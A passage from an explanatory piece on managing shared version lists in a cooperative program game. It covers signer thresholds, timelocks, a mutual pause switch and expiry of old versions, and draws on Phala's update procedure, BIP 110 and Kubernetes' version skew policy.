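- five to seven signers from at least two organisations
- approval by at least two-thirds of them, such as four out of six
- a delay of 24 to 72 hours
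- an expiry time of 7 to 14 days for each proposed change.

Both safeguards are optional. Without them, an administrator's change takes effect immediately.

Two companies that share a list should divide the signers so that neither can approve a version alone. If approval takes four of the six signers, each company can appoint three. A split of four and two would also satisfy Phala's recommendation, but one company could then approve any version without the other.

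The delay gives users time to examine a version and stop playing before it takes effect, but removing a bad version takes just as long. Phala says nobody can skip the timelock, even in an emergency, because it wants every change to be open to review. If two programs play once an hour and removal takes 48 hours, a hostile version can defect at least 48 times. To deter it, the two sides need at least 72 hours of play left when the attack begins. The user scores 48 points less than by defecting throughout, or 528 less if S = −10.

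The two sides could fix this by adding to the shared list a pause switch that either of them can use immediately. The switch has to stop cooperation on both sides at the same moment. If it stopped only one program, that program's owner could use it to defect against a counterpart that was still cooperating. When both programs stop, someone who misuses the switch gets 1 instead of 3, so neither side has a reason to misuse it.

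Phala's numbers are a supplier's recommendations. They indicate roughly how long careful operators might wait, but Phala gives no data on how many bad updates such delays have stopped.

### Why old versions need an expiry date

Users can also get past the tipping point by keeping both versions and choosing one for each counterpart. They present the old program to old CliqueBots and the new one to everyone else. If both sides compare versions before each game, they can always pick a matching pair.

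But a hostile user can also choose among the accepted versions, and will present whichever is easiest to exploit, even after nearly every honest user has moved to a safer one. If each version has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets its user defect unnoticed, the chance that at least one accepted version has such a flaw is 14% with three versions and 40% with ten.

The remaining users of an old version also become less trustworthy as a group over time. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 counterparts use version 1, and 20 of them (2%) are hostile and know how to exploit it. Once 90% of the honest users have updated, 98 honest and 20 hostile users remain. The hostile share is then 17%, already above the break-even share of about 15% for S = −10. When 99% of the honest users have updated, it reaches about two-thirds, the break-even share for the standard payoffs. A user can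 therefore be right to accept version 1 at first and refuse it months later, even though its code hasn't changed.

Whoever approves a version should set its expiry date at the same time, because otherwise someone has to remember to remove the version later. In Phala's procedure, for example, the token for an update expires after 14 days but the approval of the hash doesn't, so an operator who abandons an approved update can prepare it again later and install it without going back to the signers. BIP 110 handled expiry better, since its rules were to lapse automatically after 52,416 blocks, or about a year.

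How many versions to accept at once depends on how quickly users can update. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, publishes limits of this kind. Each Kubernetes cluster has one or more central API servers, and each of its machines runs an agent called a kubelet. Kubernetes' *Version Skew Policy* sets these limits, using the middle number of a version such as 1.36.0 to count how far apart two versions are:

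- The newest and oldest API servers in a cluster may be at most one version apart.
- A kubelet may be up to three versions older than the API server, but never newer.
- Operators upgrade the API servers first, one version at a time, and the kubelets afterwards.

In Kubernetes, the versions allowed for one component depend on the versions of the others. A cluster with API servers at 1.36 and 1.35 can't use a 1.36 kubelet, because the kubelet might contact the older server. If a kubelet is three versions behind the API server, the operator has to upgrade the kubelet before upgrading the server again. Developers of a program game could fix the upgrade order in the same way, with every side installing a version that accepts both old and new code before any side installs one that accepts only new code.

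Kubernetes used to allow kubelets to be at most two versions behind the API server. *KEP-3935* proposed testing and allowing a gap of three, so that the oldest supported kubelets would work with the newest API servers. The wider limit helps operators who upgrade once a year, but it gives the project more combinations to test.

The Kubernetes version skew policy is evidence that a large system can run on mixed versions if its developers limit how far the versions differ and fix the order of upgrades. It is weaker evidence about hostile updates, because the same operator normally controls both the API servers and the kubelets and wants them to work together. The policy also allows a 1.34 kubelet to work with a 1.37 API server, although the project maintains only versions 1.35 to 1.37. In a program game, that gap would let a counterpart present a version that no longer receives fixes, so programs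 should stop accepting a version by the time its maintenance ends.
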